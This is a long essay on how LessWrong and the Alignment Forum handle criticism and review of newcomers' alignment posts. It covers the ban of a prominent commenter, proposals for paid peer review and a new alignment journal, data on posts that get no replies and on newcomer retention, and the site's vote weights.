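Habryka justified a severe penalty with an argument from the economics of crime. If an offender gains G and the chance of catching him is p, the penalty must be greater than G/p to deter him. If moderators catch one offence in ten, the penalty must be more than ten times the gain. Habryka thinks that veiled aggression is harder to catch than open aggression, and so needs a harsher penalty. But the formula doesn't account for innocent people. Readers can see hostility where there is none, and a harsh penalty makes that mistake more harmful.

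Habryka made the decision himself. He had considered a panel of judges, but he thought that good ones would be hard to recruit and that people on panels seldom have enough at stake to do the work well. Instead he promised to take at least a few days over any ban of an established commenter and to let the person respond. Achmiz had two weeks to reply in a thread under the announcement, and he could send Habryka a statement of around 3,000 words to add to the announcement. Users who disagreed could write a post, or try to persuade Yudkowsky or the board of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the site, to replace Habryka.

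Sting soon tested the promise about posts with *Which top authors did Said Achmiz drive away?* (2025), which asked for evidence for the claim in Habryka's announcement that many top authors had cited Achmiz as a top reason for not wanting to post or comment on LessWrong. Habryka unlisted the post, so people could open it only with a direct link, and moved the question into a comment under his announcement. He said he wanted to avoid a series of posts reopening the case, and that moderators merged threads fairly routinely. Davis searched the site's data and found no other case in which moderators had unlisted an established user's personal post over the author's objections.

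This is the strongest evidence in the dispute that moderators may use their powers to hide sound criticism. Sting had asked a polite question about a factual claim, and the person who made the claim put the question where fewer people would see it. But Habryka didn't suppress the dispute altogether. In May 2026, while the ban was still in force, Davis published his 18,000-word criticism of it on LessWrong, and Vaniver answered him there.

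### How much of this applies to newcomers

Sting counted anyone with more than 5,000 karma as a top author. Three such authors had described bad or mixed experiences with Achmiz, but Sting knew of only one, Sabien, who had left because of him. Habryka had said that the conflict with Sabien played no substantial part in Achmiz's ban. Habryka had earlier named several other authors whom he thought Achmiz discouraged, including Scott Alexander and Jacob Falkovich. Alexander told Davis that he couldn't remember any personal experience with Achmiz. Habryka replied that Achmiz's name had come up when he talked to Alexander in about 2019, and Alexander said that he trusted Habryka's memory. Falkovich had written in 2018 that his bad impression of Achmiz turned positive once he learned that Achmiz was disagreeable on purpose. Habryka says that he would have banned Achmiz even if no prominent author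 had complained, because he had read enough of the threads himself.

The user sunwillrise thought that Achmiz had done some harm even if each of his comments was worth having. In *sunwillrise's shortform*, sunwillrise listed well-known authors who had left or now posted less, and suspected that Achmiz had helped "at least a bit" to push away something they had in common. This was only an impression, and one of the farewells on the list was an April Fool's joke.

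These were mostly established authors. Arnold reported in 2023 that new users also complained about nitpicking comments that seemed to miss the point, but he gave no figures, and the complaint wasn't only about Achmiz. A hostile thread would plausibly be worse for a newcomer, because she can post fewer replies, may not have enough karma to ban anyone, and has probably never seen the old thread in which moderators told Achmiz that authors don't have to answer every question.

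However, Habryka thought that Achmiz's effect on the site was unique and that little else needed to change, so a newcomer who posts in 2026 may never meet a critic like him. If she is the critic herself, authors can use the same tools against her. An author with 2,000 karma can ban her from all their posts because of one objection. She also lacks the leeway that Habryka gives to people who have done other useful work for the site. He put up with Achmiz for longer because Achmiz had built GreaterWrong and a website that hosts the Sequences.

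Someone could test Habryka's claim with the kind of site data that Davis searched, by comparing how often first-time authors posted again after a long exchange with Achmiz and how often they did when he left their posts alone. Because Achmiz chose where to comment, the comparison would need to match posts by topic and karma. Even a rough result would be better evidence than Habryka's statement, which he qualified with "probably".

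## The view that forum comments cannot replace expert review

Achmiz and Habryka disagree about how critics should behave, but both assume that someone in the thread can tell whether the post is right. Other users doubt this. They think the threads mainly lack readers who know the subject and will work through the details, and that changing the tone of the comments would not bring in such readers.

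The newcomer who trained a model on stories about honest characters got 196 honest answers to 200 tempting questions. Anyone can ask her what "robust" means, but it takes some experience with such experiments to ask how the model did before the training. If it had already given 190 honest answers, the gain of six could well be chance. An experienced reader might also ask whether the test questions resembled the training stories, or whether the result would hold if she trained the model again from a different random starting point. If no such reader comments, mistakes of this kind go uncorrected, whether the thread is polite or hostile.

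The Alignment Forum's team hoped that it would attract these readers. When they launched it, they wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or journal, but that they now expected an online forum to provide much faster and more comprehensive peer review.

### Who checks the details

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, doubted that reviews by forum users would help. The moderators had asked users to review alignment posts during the site's annual review, hoping to learn how a proper review process for the field might work, and had mentioned Shah as someone who wanted one. He replied that his view was mixed. He had often complained that alignment work was confused or stated points without arguing for them. But he said that comments on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum "don't seem very good at engaging with details" and that typical commenters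 know too little machine learning to judge the details of a technical paper. He expected them to return to old disagreements about whether a line of research was worth doing.

Another user proposed that reviewers judge a work's importance separately from whether its details are sound, and thought that forum discussions were mostly about importance. Shah said that academic referees put most of their effort into the details. They usually check only that a paper addresses a recognised problem and adds something new before they turn to its methods.

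Shah also said that reviewers would have to be better thinkers than the authors to fix the problems he saw. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed. A user objected that a reviewer only needs to make different mistakes from the author. Shah admitted he had overstated the point, though he still didn't expect reviewers to catch much. The objection seems stronger for newcomers' posts than for the established work Shah had in mind. A reader doesn't have to be cleverer than the newcomer to know that she should have tested the untrained model.

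One participant thought this pessimism was self-defeating, because if Shah and Shlegeris could see that posts were sloppy, they could presumably write reviews saying so. Shah answered that he had written several technical reviews on the forum in the previous six months. But the work that excited him was usually in papers, and he sent his comments to their authors privately. Making them public would take perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have to write for people with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard. He guessed that his public reviews had little value for anyone except the authors.

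Shah estimates that an expert who spends ten hours on one public review could have helped ten authors privately. That is a good reason to work privately, but private help leaves out authors the experts don't know. Even Shah's public reviews were mostly replies to people whose views he already knew something about. Newcomers have no such connection, so they depend on public reviews, which take experts the most time to write.

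Shah said he had low confidence in his views, and nobody in the discussion counted how many comments engaged with details. His opinion still deserves some weight because he has written both kinds of review and knows the technical field.

Seb Farquhar, a machine learning researcher, thought it unlikely that alignment researchers are already so good at sending drafts to their peers that nothing needs fixing. He expected authors to ask for too little criticism from people who think differently, because it is uncomfortable to receive and hard to use, and he expected people to offer too little because careful criticism takes effort. He worried that the field would split into cliques whose members felt good about their own work, ignored other researchers' concerns, and made serious logical mistakes because they felt so rushed.

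### How a field can learn the wrong standard

A LessWrong user described how bad judgment could perpetuate itself. If a field has no reliable way to tell good alignment research from bad, its members call research good when respected researchers think it is. A newcomer who wants respect does the kind of work those researchers recognise and adopts beliefs like theirs. If she succeeds, she becomes one of the people whose approval defines good research, and the next newcomer imitates her. This can happen even if everyone is sincere and the comments are friendly.

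The user cited several complaints by Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout. Turner thought the community had congratulated itself on being ahead of everyone else, although it had got almost nothing done on alignment until about 2022 and much of the meaningful progress had happened elsewhere. He suspected, with medium confidence, that "taking ideas seriously" had often meant changing one's life to serve the goals of powerful people in the community, and less often making unusual bets on one's own beliefs. Several times, he had apparently persuaded someone that A was true and that A implied B, but they still didn't believe B, which happened to be unpopular. He was somewhat more confident that alignment theorists protect their work from refutation by calling it "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that the field is too young to have settled methods. He noted that many standard ideas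 make no testable predictions until the start of AI takeoff, when AI abilities grow very rapidly.

These are one researcher's impressions, and some of them have innocent explanations. Someone who accepts that A implies B but finds B very implausible has good reason to doubt A. To show that people were conforming, Turner would need evidence that they resisted unpopular conclusions more than equally surprising popular ones. His complaint about testability is easier to check, since anyone can search a list of well-regarded posts for predictions that could turn out false before takeoff.

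The user who cited Turner wanted competitions in which judges compare two anonymous alignment proposals point by point and decide which has the better answer to each possible safety problem. Hiding the names would stop judges from favouring well-known authors, but it wouldn't help much if the judges had all learned the same mistaken idea of what a good proposal looks like. The argument about entrenchment is therefore a reason to use reviewers from outside the community as well as more expert ones.

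### What academic referees offer

Academic peer review guarantees an author some readers, whereas a newcomer's forum post may get no comments. ICLR (2026), a large machine learning conference, reported that 18,054 reviewers had written 76,139 reviews for its 2026 meeting. That is an average of at least four reviews for each paper that the organisers did not reject at the outset.

But a guaranteed review isn't always a good one. In an earlier discussion, a physicist with a few peer-reviewed publications reported that the only useful comment they had received from a referee pointed out a typo in an equation. The rest were about whether the paper deserved to be published. The physicist thought others in the field had similar experiences. They later became more hopeful after hearing that peer review sometimes works well and realising that a personal request to review a particular work might make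 them try harder.

Farquhar, who favoured more reviewing, gave four reasons why alignment researchers avoid the existing venues:

- The venues are very slow, and people consider a four-month turnaround good.
- Few of their referees are experts in alignment, so reviews are poor and complain about distractions.
- The referees often put in little effort.
- Many alignment researchers have never learned to write the kind of paper that machine learning conferences accept, and a bad first experience puts them off.

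The alignment track at the 2026 conference of the AAAI, an association of AI researchers, took 99 days to reach final decisions, only a little less than Farquhar's four months. Full papers were due on 1 August 2025 and final decisions on 8 November, though some authors learned of their rejection after six weeks. On LessWrong, a newcomer whose post passes moderation can have comments the same day. Low effort among reviewers may be partly due to workload, since ICLR's reviewers each wrote more than four reviews on average. ICLR's organisers also had to deal with language models in both submissions and reviews.

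David Krueger, an academic who works on AI safety, urged alignment researchers to turn more of their work into papers. A researcher who applies neuroscience to alignment objected to this as general advice. He thought that getting results into a machine learning conference could halve what some people figured out and shared with the field, or worse, because it would affect their choice of projects. He reached neuroscientists by writing posts for them and emailing them about their papers. Some told him that he might be the first person, other than their collaborators and the referees, to read a paper of theirs closely. This suggests that publishing a paper doesn't guarantee many careful readers.

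Another participant, who wrote for both forums and journals, replied that authors who consider only the burden on themselves will publish too little, because other people get most of the benefit. He also thought authors can easily believe they are making progress when referees would quickly show that their work repeats research they had never heard of or isn't thought through. Writing for referees forced him to think more clearly. He suggested starting with a preprint, which takes less time. An author can also submit it to a journal for feedback and decide afterwards whether to finish the process.

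He told the neuroscience researcher that few people are so good at finding their own critics. The researcher also had a doctorate, whereas people early in their careers may struggle to be taken seriously without a publication record. Newcomers therefore have the strongest reason to write papers, but they are also the least likely to know how. Farquhar said doctoral students spend much of their first year or two learning to write them. That is a lot of preparation for the master's student who wants to find out whether a 2,000-word argument has an obvious hole.

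### An attempt at peer review on the forum

Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret tried to bring careful reviewing to the Alignment Forum. They invited suggestions of work to review and wrote long public assessments that were as close to peer review as they could manage. They explained in *Review of “Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute”* that they wanted to know how much useful criticism people would find if they treated reviewing as part of their job, whether any alignment researcher could usefully review any other's work, and which kinds of review would help the field.

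The post they reviewed there was by Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress. He asked how likely developers would be to build AI that transforms the world if they had a trillion times more computing power but only the knowledge of 2020. A trillion is 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Ajeya Cotra, another forecaster, had in effect answered 50%, and Kokotajlo argued for a higher figure. He calculated that if the answer was 80% and the rest of Cotra's model stayed the same, the median date for such AI would fall in the late 2030s.

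The reviewers objected that Kokotajlo's argument mattered only if developers could get a trillion times more computing power soon. Kokotajlo replied in the comments on the review that he didn't believe they could, and that he was using the extreme case to learn about smaller increases. He argued that if a trillionfold increase would very probably be enough, then a millionfold increase was also more likely to be enough than Cotra thought. Shimi reread the post and found that he had misread a word. Kokotajlo had written that most of the probability should lie *by* a certain amount of computing power, and Shimi had read *at*.

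Shimi conceded the misreading but thought that a version of the objection still held. He asked why showing how to make a thing for a trillion dollars should make anyone more confident that it can be made for a million. Kokotajlo answered that when evidence rules out some possibilities, we should redistribute their probability proportionally among all the remaining ones. Another commenter used an example with two coins to show that this rule can fail.

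Suppose you toss two fair coins. You score 1 if the first lands heads, 2 if the first lands tails and the second heads, and 3 if both land tails. The chances are 50%, 25% and 25%. You then learn that the second coin landed heads, which rules out a score of 3. If you share out its 25% between the other scores in proportion to their chances, you get 67% for a score of 1 and 33% for a score of 2. But the first coin is still equally likely to have landed either way, so the right answer is 50% each. Kokotajlo pointed out that the second coin's result also rules out half of the ways to score 1, so sharing in proportion works if you count every combination of the two coins separately.

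The same problem can arise in the forecast. Someone may think researchers need new ideas for AI to succeed with modest computing power. Evidence that existing methods would work with a trillion times more power then does little to raise their estimate of the chance of early success. Kokotajlo said this made a fair amount of sense, but he thought existing methods might also work with much smaller increases. The discussion had moved from a misreading to a disagreement about a specific assumption, in a thread where the author had the time and standing to argue at length.

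The correction didn't reach everyone who used the review. The organiser of a prize for reviews later discussed it without having read much of the exchange in the comments below it. When Kokotajlo objected, the organiser agreed that the reviewers had not described his argument fairly, but still valued their close reading of the examples. Kokotajlo supported giving them a prize.

The three reviewers did not turn their trial into a lasting service, perhaps because, as the prize organiser said, serious reviews take a lot of work and bring little reward. Their approach also worried a user, who thought they should ask authors for permission. A public review can be distressing, and an author's friends are more likely to read it than a review on a conference website. People also use forums to try out rough ideas, and might stop if a prominent negative review could follow. One of the reviewers answered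 that anyone who publishes research on an open forum should value a thoughtful review, but agreed to notify authors routinely. For the first two reviews, the reviewers had asked people what they wanted reviewed. A newcomer might gladly volunteer, though she would have more to fear from a negative review than Kokotajlo did.

### A journal for alignment research

Farquhar had been considering a journal that would pay for careful reviews, reject unsuitable papers within a week and return first reviews within two weeks. Another user preferred to pay reviewers on the existing forums, because he thought a new journal would split readers' attention. This user wanted the Alignment Forum to rank research by structured reviews and citations instead of votes. Others had suggested journals or conferences before, but nobody had found the time to run one.

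The organisers of ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, tried peer review on a small scale. They published nine papers after the first meeting in 2024, which about 120 people attended. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025), in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, reported that the process took more than eight months and should have taken at most two. The organisers randomly assigned each author two papers to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. They also found it hard to apply a consistent standard, but they received enough submissions and were satisfied with the overall quality.

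For the second conference, in 2025, the organisers offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. One reviewer per accepted paper could earn another $100 by writing a "reviewer abstract", a public summary of the paper's contents, strengths and weaknesses. The total came to about $850 a paper. First reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer authors after the conference. The organisers had expected authors and reviewers to argue over the abstracts but saw very little of this.

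The abstracts the organisers later published as examples do engage with details. In one, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann warned that the theorems in a paper on decision theory rest on strong assumptions, including that copies of an agent can recognise one another and coordinate. Another reviewer noted that a model of how AI abilities grow with size leaves out the training process. This is the kind of criticism Shah found lacking on the forums, although the organisers chose the examples to show the format at its best.

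Riedel and Dan MacKinlay then set out to found a permanent journal. In *An Alignment Journal* (2026), they hoped eventually to publish papers about a month after submission and promised to release figures on turnaround, reviewers' workload and authors' satisfaction. They acknowledged that the project could fail by wasting researchers' time or becoming another place to chase status.

Under a more detailed plan, also titled *An Alignment Journal*, editors will look for reviewers across the whole research community. They will also announce papers under review so that anyone can volunteer, and will judge volunteers by their expertise. Reviewers will stay anonymous during a private discussion with the authors, but if the editors accept the paper, they will publish the reviewers' names by default. The founders chose privacy partly because they think public review makes people less honest and more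 combative. So even people who think the forums mainly lack expertise have to consider how critics and authors treat each other.

Under the plan's trial payment schedule, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review. The reviewer would also earn $100 for each week the review came in ahead of a four-week deadline, and $300 for the reviewer abstract. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one, delivered two weeks early with the abstract, would earn $1,500. The founders expect to spend about $3,000 a paper on reviewers. They estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000, so reviewing would add between 1.5% and 6%. They admit that payment might create conflicts of interest, and that many government employees and foreign students could not accept it.

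According to *The Alignment Journal* (2026), the journal has eight senior editors, but its staff were still inviting selected authors to submit and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. They had not announced any published papers, so the journal's results cannot yet be compared with the forums'. The editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared, and they welcome failed attempts and refutations. Their interests will shape what they accept, which could create the same kind of entrenchment that Turner criticised on the forums, though several editors come from universities and other fields.

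The master's student might qualify, because the editors accept conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong". She would first have to post a preprint and persuade them that, for at least some alignment researchers, nothing else would be more valuable to read. The newcomer with the honesty experiment would probably fail, because the editors reject papers that propose unprincipled training methods and support them mainly with performance results. They would return her paper without review, so she would still need someone on LessWrong to ask how the model performed before she trained it.

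## Which newcomers get an answer, and which of them keep posting

Someone on LessWrong may ask the newcomer how her model did before the training, or nobody may comment at all. The three views of the forums mostly concern what happens once people reply, not the separate problem of getting no comments.

Nobody seems to have counted how many newcomers get an answer or how many of them keep posting. The closest evidence is one user's search for unanswered posts, some site statistics from 2018 and 2019, and a few people's accounts of what discouraged them.

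### Posts that readers upvoted and nobody discussed

The search began in the winter of 2021–22, after alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy told other researchers on a weekly call that she wanted feedback on a post she had written with Alexander Appel. It had been on the Alignment Forum for more than five weeks and had no comments. Evan Murphy, who was on the call, thought she seemed a bit frustrated. He could see why, since he understood the post to propose the first formal decision theory to deal with a problem that had been open for years.

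Murphy wondered what else people had overlooked. As he explained in *Promising posts on AF that have fallen through the cracks*, he went through about 200 posts on the Alignment Forum and picked out those that met four conditions:

- the post had at least 20 points, which he took as a sign that readers found it interesting;
- nobody except its authors had commented on it or linked to it on the Alignment Forum;
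- it was more than two weeks old;
- it was original research, so he skipped event announcements and links to work published elsewhere.

He offered the list as a set of examples and did not expect every post on it to need comments, since some might be so straightforward that readers had nothing to add. He thought it worth reminding readers of a post from time to time if there was even a 10% chance that they had forgotten it and that its author was stuck without feedback. Authors may be too shy to do this themselves.

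The search is weak evidence about newcomers. Murphy required 20 points, which excluded posts with few votes, probably including many by newcomers. Every post on the Alignment Forum was also either written by a member or promoted there. And a post without comments there may have had a long discussion on LessWrong. Murphy did find that researchers can upvote a post without anyone on the Alignment Forum criticizing it, so a newcomer with a good score can't assume that somebody has checked her argument.

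### A difficult post by an established researcher

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, addresses naturalized induction, the problem of how an agent should learn about a world that it is part of. The standard mathematical model of an ideal agent puts the agent outside the world, where it receives observations and sends back actions. Kosoy and Appel argue that such an agent would make odd mistakes. If someone throws a towel over its camera, every pixel turns black. This is a very simple event from the agent's point of view, so the agent takes seriously the possibility that the world works differently whenever it happens, even though covering a camera doesn't change physics. In their theory, the agent forms hypotheses about the physical world and about which computations that world carries out, then locates itself by working out where its own program is running.

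Few readers could have got this far quickly. The formal part begins by replacing the "infradistributions" of earlier posts with "ultradistributions", and its first paragraphs define several more objects. The post includes a reference section for readers who get lost, and the proofs fill two further posts. Someone who wanted to find a mistake would first have to learn the notation and probably read the earlier posts.

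One reader wrote under Murphy's post that they had really wanted to look into the theory, but had put it off because the notation was dense and unfamiliar, and then forgot about it. They also had a new baby and a paper to revise. They said it would have helped if someone had posted a comment summarising their own takeaways from the post. A first comment can therefore make later criticism more likely even if it isn't critical itself.

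Kosoy was not a newcomer. When Daniel Filan interviewed her for his podcast on alignment research in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she had worked in the field for about seven years and was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. So difficult mathematics can keep readers silent even when they know the author. An unknown author would probably do worse, though one case can't show by how much. Learning a formalism takes hours, and a reader who has never heard of the author has less reason to expect the effort to be worthwhile.

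Kosoy also had ways of getting attention that most newcomers lack. She raised the matter on a call with other researchers, one of whom then wrote a post about it, and Filan later devoted a whole episode to the theory.

Commenters suggested several remedies to Murphy. One proposed letting authors flag a post as needing feedback, which would return it to the front page at intervals until people had discussed it. Under a variant, commenters on a flagged post would earn double karma, with the extra taken from the author's total. That would be little use to newcomers, who have hardly any karma. Another participant asked whether a poor comment was better than none. Murphy thought it probably was, because a remark that seems obvious to the commenter may be just what the author needs. He also admitted that his search hadn't considered whether the comments on other posts were useful to the posts'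 authors.

Some people do look for neglected posts to comment on, and they may be the only ones who reply to a newcomer. One reader said Murphy's post had prompted them to comment on an article about how DeepMind trained a set of AI agents. In 2025 another user described going through LessWrong posts with no comments and trying to say one thing they liked about each and ask about one thing that confused them.

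### Other reasons for silence

Murphy also thought readers might have been busy over the holidays, or the post might have dropped off the front page. Newcomers' posts may get no comments for reasons unrelated to notation or timing.

A post may be too long to attract many comments. Ruben Bloom, who analysed data for the LessWrong team, reported in *Data Analysis of LW* (2019) that the median post had about 1,000 words, twice as many as before the current team relaunched the site in 2017. Comments had become scarcer as posts got longer, and he vaguely suspected a connection. He guessed that people had once used LessWrong for some of the things they now did on Facebook and other social media. If he was right, longer posts and fewer comments both resulted from a change in what people wanted from the site, and the master's student would not necessarily get more replies by cutting her 2,000 words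 in half.

An unclear opening may matter more. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy recommends making informative text easy to skim, because readers skim to decide what to read closely. Her own post with Appel opens with a summary that would lose most skimmers, because it describes hypotheses about "the cartesian product of computations and physical states". An example about a towel, which almost anyone could follow, appears much later, in brackets.

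If a post repeats an old argument, readers who remember the earlier discussion may not want to repeat it, and those who don't may have no objection to make. To help the author, someone has to find the old thread and explain how it applies to her post. The moderators reject posts for ignoring earlier discussion, so they must think newcomers often do this. But it's hard to tell how many readers stay silent for this reason, since people rarely explain why they didn't comment.

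Readers may also suspect that a language model wrote the post. In *Raemon's Shortform*, Arnold, who posts as Raemon, gave what may be the nearest thing to a recent rejection rate. He said that the moderators usually have about 30 new users to process each morning, and fairly often about 60. He felt that they reject more than half, and probably more than three quarters, for submitting poor AI-written text. He added that the moderators often put the task off, so cases pile up and the morning figures may overstate how many new users arrive each day.

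Those posts never reach ordinary readers, but people who know about them may be quicker to distrust an unfamiliar author. In a discussion on the page *All of No77e's Comments + Replies*, a user asked the people who wrote two posts, by name, whether they had copied any parts from a language model. The user didn't want to accuse them but thought the answer mattered to the argument. Authors can answer such a question when someone asks it, but they won't learn of the suspicion if a reader closes the page without commenting.

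An author who gets no comments may not know whether readers ignored her argument or read it and found nothing to say. In 2019 a user asked LessWrong to show authors how many views their posts had received, because ten upvotes from 15 views mean something very different from ten upvotes from 100. The site recorded views but showed the numbers only to administrators. One objection to showing them to authors was that the most viewed posts were often closer to clickbait than to what the team wanted.

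### A rejected author's account

Some newcomers never get a comment thread because their first post fails review. LessWrong rejected one newcomer's post, which proposed life as a standard for measuring whether an AI is aligned. The newcomer described the rejection on the Effective Altruism Forum, a separate site for people interested in doing good effectively.

According to the author, the first feedback was that the draft was too simple, so they added detail. The next feedback was that it was too complex, so they simplified it. A moderator then declined to read it in enough detail to make a decision, and did not expect to approve any version as a first post. The author emailed the team, got no answer and commented in LessWrong's open thread, after which the moderators banned the account.

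A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum skimmed the rejected post and told the author that its thoughts seemed scattered, which made it hard to follow and therefore hard to give feedback on. The author thanked the reader for "honest, genuine feedback" and said they would have simplified the post if they had heard this earlier. But the author also reported that someone had already called the draft too complex.

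We have only the author's account, and the moderator may well have been right to reject the post. But the author had asked to be told, in terms they could understand, if the idea was wrong or even delusional, and the reader's few sentences came closer to doing that than the moderator's refusal did. We can't tell from this case how LessWrong's commenters would have treated the author, because they never saw the post.

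### How many new users stay

For his 2019 analysis, Bloom grouped LessWrong users by how long ago they had first posted, commented, voted or viewed a page while logged in. He counted anyone who had first posted within the previous 90 days as a new poster. The number of people posting each month was about three quarters of what it had been in the site's earlier years, but the share of new posters among them had stayed almost constant, except during a slump between 2015 and 2017.

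Commenting had not recovered as much. New commenters made up their highest share since 2013, but there were still far fewer commenters in total than before, and about half of them had been commenting for more than two years. Newcomers were therefore writing posts at close to the old rate for a smaller group of potential critics. Bloom left out posts with two or fewer upvotes, so his figures miss many authors whom readers ignored or disliked. He also thought some old users had opened new accounts after the relaunch, which would make them look like newcomers.

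Fewer commenters doesn't necessarily mean fewer comments per post. In 2018 Achmiz published charts of the site's history, and one user thought they showed a slow decline in comments per post. A LessWrong team member thought the median had risen a little since the relaunch and the mean had probably stayed about the same. He attributed the flat mean to Scott Alexander's move to his own blog, since Alexander's posts attracted huge numbers of comments.

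The median is more useful to a newcomer than the mean. Suppose ten posts appear in a week, and nine get 4 comments each while the tenth gets 200. The mean is 23.6, but the median is 4, which is much closer to what an ordinary author can expect. A median for first posts alone would be better still, but neither Achmiz nor Bloom published one. Another long-time user found it strange that alignment posts were getting so few comments compared with the site's old posts on decision theory, even though more people must have been working on alignment by then. All of this was before the recent surge of interest in AI, so the figures may be quite different today.

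Bloom also looked briefly at how many new users came back. About 30% returned in the first month after signing up, much as in earlier years, but only about 5% were still returning after three months, compared with about 20% before. Bloom had low confidence in these figures and warned that he might have made coding mistakes. They also cover everyone who opened an account, even people who never wrote anything, so we can't use them to tell whether harsh replies or silence drove authors away.

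### What people say about leaving

After the moderators banned Achmiz in 2025, a former reader said they had drifted away from LessWrong many years before. They had been afraid of Achmiz and attributed "maybe 1/8" of their decision to him. The larger reason was the effort of learning all the site's concepts. They had commented only occasionally and did not mention writing any posts.

The reader had also come to the thread because someone in another online circle encouraged them to. That person said the reader had already told the story there unprompted. The same person had offered $5 to anyone who disagreed with the ban and would say so in the thread. The story may well be sincere, but we can't tell from it how many others felt the same way. If the reader's reasons were typical, the moderators would keep more readers by making the site's ideas easier to learn than by banning a critic.

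The ban also put off a frequent commenter who valued criticism like Achmiz's. They announced in the same thread that they were deactivating their account in protest. Several users, including some who supported the ban, asked them to stay.

A mentor of new alignment researchers reported that most of the people they had worked with lived far from the Bay Area, London and other alignment hubs. These newcomers' only contact with the field was through what the mentor called "a sparse opaque section of text", and this had discouraged some of them more than anything else. When people get so little feedback, they may read far too much into a single bad response. The mentor acknowledged that this experience was probably not typical.

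### How much one bad reception should count

The mentor was responding to Lawrence Chan's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023). Chan, an AI safety researcher, argued that people entering the field take negative judgments too seriously. He knew a few who had given up after training programmes rejected them, and many more who were too scared to apply for any technical job after one bad interaction with a leading researcher.

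Chan thought such judgments were unreliable partly because evaluators have so little to go on. First-round reviewers for Berkeley's AI doctoral programme, for instance, spend only about ten minutes on each application. In 2015 a workshop organiser told Chan that he was probably not good enough at mathematics to contribute to AI safety, and reviewers later harshly criticised the first draft of his first paper. Beth Barnes, who was leading a project to evaluate AI models when Chan wrote, recalled that managers had twice chosen not to keep working with her.

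Chan collected these encouraging stories from people who carried on and succeeded. To know how often an early rejection is wrong, we would also need to hear from people who carried on and failed.

An anonymous senior researcher gave Chan figures on 60 junior people whom the researcher had met before 2021 and who already wanted to work on AI safety. The researcher tried to recall how promising each had seemed, on a ten-point scale, and then rated each again based on what that person had done since. The average rating rose by only 0.05, but the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 47% of the ratings moved by more than a point, which is a large change because most of the scores were between 5 and 8. The two people with the highest later ratings had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

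The researcher treated the numbers with caution, having guessed the earlier ratings years later. Knowing how people turned out may have made those guesses closer to the later ratings, in which case the real first impressions were even less accurate.

Chan was writing about applications, first meetings and jobs, so his argument only partly applies to comment threads. A blunt commenter may have spent only a few minutes reading a newcomer's post, so the comment is weak evidence of how good a researcher the newcomer could become. It may still be strong evidence about the post. If a commenter says she never tested the untrained model, she can check whether that's true, however rude the commenter was.

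A newcomer has more reason to discount a comment that dismisses her whole line of research. Chan warns that people may reject an idea because its author explained it badly. One of his commenters added that senior researchers disagree widely about which lines of research are useful, and wanted evaluators to judge junior researchers separately from their chosen direction. Silence is even weaker evidence against a post. Kosoy's post got no comments for five weeks, although at least one reader wanted to study it.

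Chan wrote the post in about four hours and warned that some people need the opposite advice. In late 2024, a reader thought the post had become more relevant because more people wanted to enter the field while many potential mentors were busy with their own research. If so, newcomers have fewer chances to get a careful judgment in private and may pay even more attention to what strangers write under their posts.

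### How to count the replies

LessWrong's posts and comments are public, so a researcher could count the replies to a random sample of 300 first posts on alignment from January to June 2026. Like Murphy, she would leave out announcements and bare links, but she would include posts with low or negative scores. She should also note which authors already had colleagues on the site, because those authors could ask for attention much as Kosoy did.

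For comparison, she would need 300 posts from the same months by authors with at least ten earlier posts, matched to the first group by topic and length. She should not match them by karma. If readers vote more readily for familiar names, newcomers have to write better posts to reach 20 points, and comparing posts with equal scores would hide part of their disadvantage.

She would count only substantive replies from people other than the post's author, such as "How did the model do before training?", and exclude comments like "Great post" and "This is confused." Two people should classify the comments separately, without seeing names or scores. They could also record whether each post opens clearly, uses unfamiliar notation or mentions earlier discussion, to help distinguish the reasons posts get no replies. A check after two weeks would catch most early replies, and another after 90 days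 would catch slower answers to difficult posts.

Suppose 50% of the newcomers' posts and 65% of the other posts received a substantive reply within two weeks. With 300 posts in each group, the margin of error on the 15-point gap would be about 8 points, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain it.

This sample would be too small to show whether replies keep people posting. If 5% of the newcomers were still posting after three months, that would be only 15 people. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 5% to 8%, the researcher would need roughly 1,050 newcomers who got a substantive reply and as many who didn't. She would also have to compare people who joined at around the same time, because the site has changed so much.

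Better posts may attract more replies, and their authors may be more likely to return anyway, so a link between replies and returning wouldn't show that the replies caused it. An experiment could test this. Volunteers could wait until a first post had gone a week without comments, then toss a coin to decide whether to write a substantive reply. If the authors who got these replies posted again more often than those who didn't, the replies would be the most likely reason.

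## How votes and well-known commenters decide which criticisms are seen

Votes hardly affect what a newcomer can learn from her critics, because she receives a notification for each reply to her post, whatever its score. They do affect what other people read, mainly in long threads. Most readers will see all the comments under a post that has three, but many will stop after the first few if there are sixty, so an objection near the bottom does little to change what people believe about the post.

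### How much a vote counts

The site's reference page, *vote strength*, listed these vote weights in November 2025. Each row applies until the voter reaches the karma shown in the next row.

| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 250 | 1 | 4 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
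| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 11 |
| 75,000 | 2 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 175,000 | 2 | 14 |
| 250,000 | 2 | 15 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

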